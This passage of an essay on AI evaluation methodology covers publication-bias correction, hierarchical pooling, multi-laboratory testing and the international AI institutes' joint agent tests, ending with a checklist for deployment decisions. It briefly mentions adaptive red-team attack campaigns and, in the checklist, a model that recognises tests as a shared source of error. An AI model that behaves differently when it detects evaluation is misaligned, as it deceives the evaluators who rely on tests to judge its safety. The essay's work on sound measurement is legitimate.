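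For the rarest failures, a larger benchmark and a larger pool may both be impractical. Kaur suggests using attack campaigns that adapt to the model's answers, if the evaluator can show that they usually succeed against a dangerous model and usually fail against a safe one. If, for illustration, the success rates are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts when testing a failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05%. To measure the actual success rates, evaluators need a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and another known to be acceptable. They must also count each campaign as one trial, because its prompts depend on one another.

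### Correcting only the studies that need it

Using both sources can be better than choosing one, if the method treats them differently. *Examining reproducibility in psychology* (van Aert and van Assen, 2017) combines a significant original study with a replication by taking the original's significance into account. In the invented case, the method would treat a published drop of 10.6 pp as roughly what selection would produce if the true drop were 2 pp.

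The choice of method can change conclusions considerably. Psychonomic Society's *From Replication to Reproducible knowledge* describes a set of psychology replications, 34% of which were significant on their own. Combining each with its original study raised the share to 70% in an ordinary fixed-effect analysis, but the share was considerably lower with the hybrid method. The original studies had probably overestimated their effects, though a lower share of significant results doesn't prove greater accuracy.

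van Aert (2023), in *Meta-analyzing non-preregistered and preregistered studies*, extends the idea to larger pools. The extended method corrects the unregistered studies for publication bias and leaves the preregistered ones alone. In two applications, to the claims that the colour red increases romantic attraction and that reminders of money change behaviour, the average effect was substantially closer to zero than in an ordinary random-effects analysis. van Aert recommends the method as a sensitivity analysis whenever a pool contains both kinds of study.

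The method can also show how little a heavily selected pool adds. In the invented case, the twenty significant studies give an estimate with a standard error of about 2.5 pp, even if the analyst knows the publication filter exactly. When combined with the large evaluation, which has a standard error of 0.6 pp, this estimate receives about 5% of the weight and lowers the standard error only to 0.58 pp.

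Preregistration doesn't guarantee an unbiased study. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Contrary to its hypotheses, it did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects among the preregistered studies. Researchers may have followed their plans loosely, or registered mainly the studies they expected to succeed. An analyst should therefore read each plan before exempting a study from bias correction.

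Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019) set out three conditions for a valid meta-analysis of one team's own studies. The team must properly preregister every study, follow the plans in all essential respects, and decide which studies to include before running any of them. A developer that chooses which of its safety tests to pool after seeing the results fails the third condition, even if every test was sound.

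### Hierarchical models

The hierarchical model that pooled the five tasks in the laboratory biology trial pulled imprecise results towards the average. An analyst can combine results from several configurations in the same way. In the simplest form, the estimate for one configuration is

w × y + (1 − w) × M, with w = tau² / (tau² + s²),

where y is the result in that configuration, s is its standard error and M is the average over configurations. With a tau of 5 pp, a study with a standard error of 4.4 pp keeps 56% of the weight and the large evaluation keeps 99%. With a tau of 1 pp, the shares are 5% and 74%.

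This works well if M is right. If M comes from the selected pool, which exaggerates the drop by 8.6 pp, the model carries that bias into the large evaluation's estimate. At a tau of 1 pp, it would raise that estimate from 2 to about 4.3 pp, making a good result worse.

The analyst can add a term for the bias of unregistered studies, so that M depends mainly on registered ones. But with only one registered configuration, the analyst can't tell from the data whether the two sources differ because the pool is biased or because that configuration is unusual, and would have to rely on prior assumptions. A registered evaluation of several configurations provides data on both the average and the spread, and the published studies can add information about settings that the evaluation left out.

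### One protocol in several laboratories

Repeating an evaluation in several laboratories protects against the habits and mistakes of a single team. How much it helps depends on whether the laboratories also vary the configuration. The table assumes a spread of 5 pp between configurations and 2 pp between laboratories, with the same total number of prompts in every design. (These figures are illustrative.)

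| Design | Typical error for the average effect |
|---|---|
| One laboratory, one configuration | 5.4 pp |
| Six laboratories, all with the same configuration | 5.1 pp |
| One laboratory, six configurations | 2.9 pp |
| Six laboratories, each with a different configuration | 2.3 pp |

Two studies of infants illustrate the difference between these designs. In ManyBabies 1, laboratories tested whether infants prefer the way adults speak to babies, and the infants' ages, the language and the method varied between laboratories. The average effect was 0.35, compared with 0.67 in an earlier meta-analysis. In ManyBabies 4, 37 laboratories used the same protocol and videos to test whether infants prefer helpful characters. Only 49.34% did, compared with about two thirds in an earlier meta-analysis.

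Li and colleagues used the earlier literature to forecast each site's result in both projects before looking at the outcomes. Allowing for publication bias improved the prediction intervals. For ManyBabies 4, however, none of their models' intervals contained the results as often as they should have, and the standardised protocol left little variation that could help explain why. Li and colleagues recommend that future projects vary a few features chosen in advance. In their own data, though, adjusting for such features barely improved the forecasts even for ManyBabies 1, so the recommendation rests mainly on simulations.

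Before running a large evaluation, AI developers could also use the published studies to calculate prediction intervals for the result, one for each of several assumed degrees of selection. A result outside every interval would suggest that the literature was more biased than assumed, or that the evaluation measured something different from what the studies measured.

Governments have begun to run joint AI evaluations through a group of national institutes now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The group, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), described a first pilot, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes, to work out how to test models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) covers a second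 exercise, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

Seah and colleagues report the third exercise, which tested AI agents in two strands. In the strand on fraud and leaks, Singapore ran all the tests in nine languages, and institutes with speakers of each language checked the results. One model passed an average of 46% of the safety tasks and the other 23%. Each model attempted the 156 tasks once in each language, so a pass rate near 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and most differences between languages are hard to interpret. The automated judges' verdicts differed from those of human reviewers on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language, and were usually more lenient.

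The other strand, on cyberattack skills, came closer to the last design in the table. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the European Union first ran the same baseline on two AI models, making ten attempts at each of 119 tasks from two benchmarks. Each institute then changed different settings. They analysed the results with HiBayES, a hierarchical statistical model developed by the UK AI Security Institute, which groups tasks by benchmark and shares information between the estimates for the two AI models.

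The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any other factor. Changing the prompt and removing individual tools had no significant effect, while making word choice more random lowered one model's score. Doubling the output limit barely helped the same model, even though it had reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark. If the institutes had tested only one configuration, they could not have ruled out the limit as the cause of those failures.

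Repeated attempts were also useful. For about half of the tasks on the easier benchmark, the models succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so it would have been better to test another configuration than to make a sixth attempt.

The joint testing exercise covered only two models and two benchmarks, so it reveals little about how much results vary between models or between benchmarks, and the choice of benchmark turned out to matter most. Shared code and tasks can also introduce the same error at every laboratory. The institutes treated the exercise mainly as a way to develop methods. An agreed protocol also lacks the public predictions and decision rules of a preregistration.

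Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national institutes fill this gap by hosting a secure registry with restricted access and independent review of methods before data collection. This would suit studies whose details are too dangerous to publish. The network's guidance does not yet propose such a registry. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) recommends identical scoring for all models, but allows different prompts when the aim is to measure the most each model can do. It covers automated capability tests and excludes agents, human uplift, models' behavioural tendencies, and the interpretation of results. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents next.

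### Six questions for a decision

The order below puts first the questions that can settle the choice without any statistics.

1. Which outcome does the decision depend on, and for which users? Set aside any source that measures a different outcome, however precise it is.
2. Will the developer deploy the configuration that the single evaluation tested? If so, and if the evaluation was sound, use its result.
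3. How did studies enter the pool, and do they share prompts, models or judges? If the analyst can't find the unpublished results, assume several degrees of selection.
4. How much does the effect vary between configurations, and how many did the single evaluation cover? Compare the plausible bias with the thresholds above.
5. Could both sources share an error, such as a biased judge or a model that recognises tests? If so, their agreement adds little confidence.
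6. Does the better estimate, with its full uncertainty, settle the decision? If not, run a new evaluation of the intended system.

A health service deciding whether to offer a chatbot to the public needs to know whether people make safer decisions with it than with their usual sources. The 83 pooled accuracy studies measured how well models diagnose written cases, so the first question rules them out as an estimate of this effect. The British trial with 1,298 participants measured the right kind of outcome, but the models it tested are out of date, and the service would probably offer a newer one.

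A single trial also can't show how much the effect varies between systems. Diagnosis results were much better with a specialised chatbot in China, which suggests that the effect may vary greatly. The British trial is therefore a reason for the service to be cautious. To estimate the effect of its own chatbot, the service would need to run a new trial, for which it could copy the British design.

For AI persuasion, the choice depends on what the decision-maker wants to know. If a campaign is choosing between canvassers and a chatbot for live text conversations, the expert study tested nearly the same situation and deserves more weight than the seven-study meta-analysis. Someone who wants the average difference between AI and human persuaders across formats and topics has to compare the errors of the two estimates. The meta-analysis has a standard error of about 0.036 and a tau of about 0.11,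 and the expert study has a standard error of about 0.03. With these figures, the expert study is the better guide to that average only if the pooled estimate's bias exceeds about 0.11, or roughly 3 percentage points of attitude change.

Publication bias of that size is possible but unproven, and the two checks for it conflicted. The age of the models is a stronger reason to doubt the pooled estimate. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points, so newer models alone could push the pooled estimate's error past the threshold. The meta-analysis is probably the better source for the average across the models it covers, and the expert study is probably better for current models in conversation. Neither compares current models with people who write single messages, such as leaflets or emails, so a campaign that plans to use such messages would need a new test.
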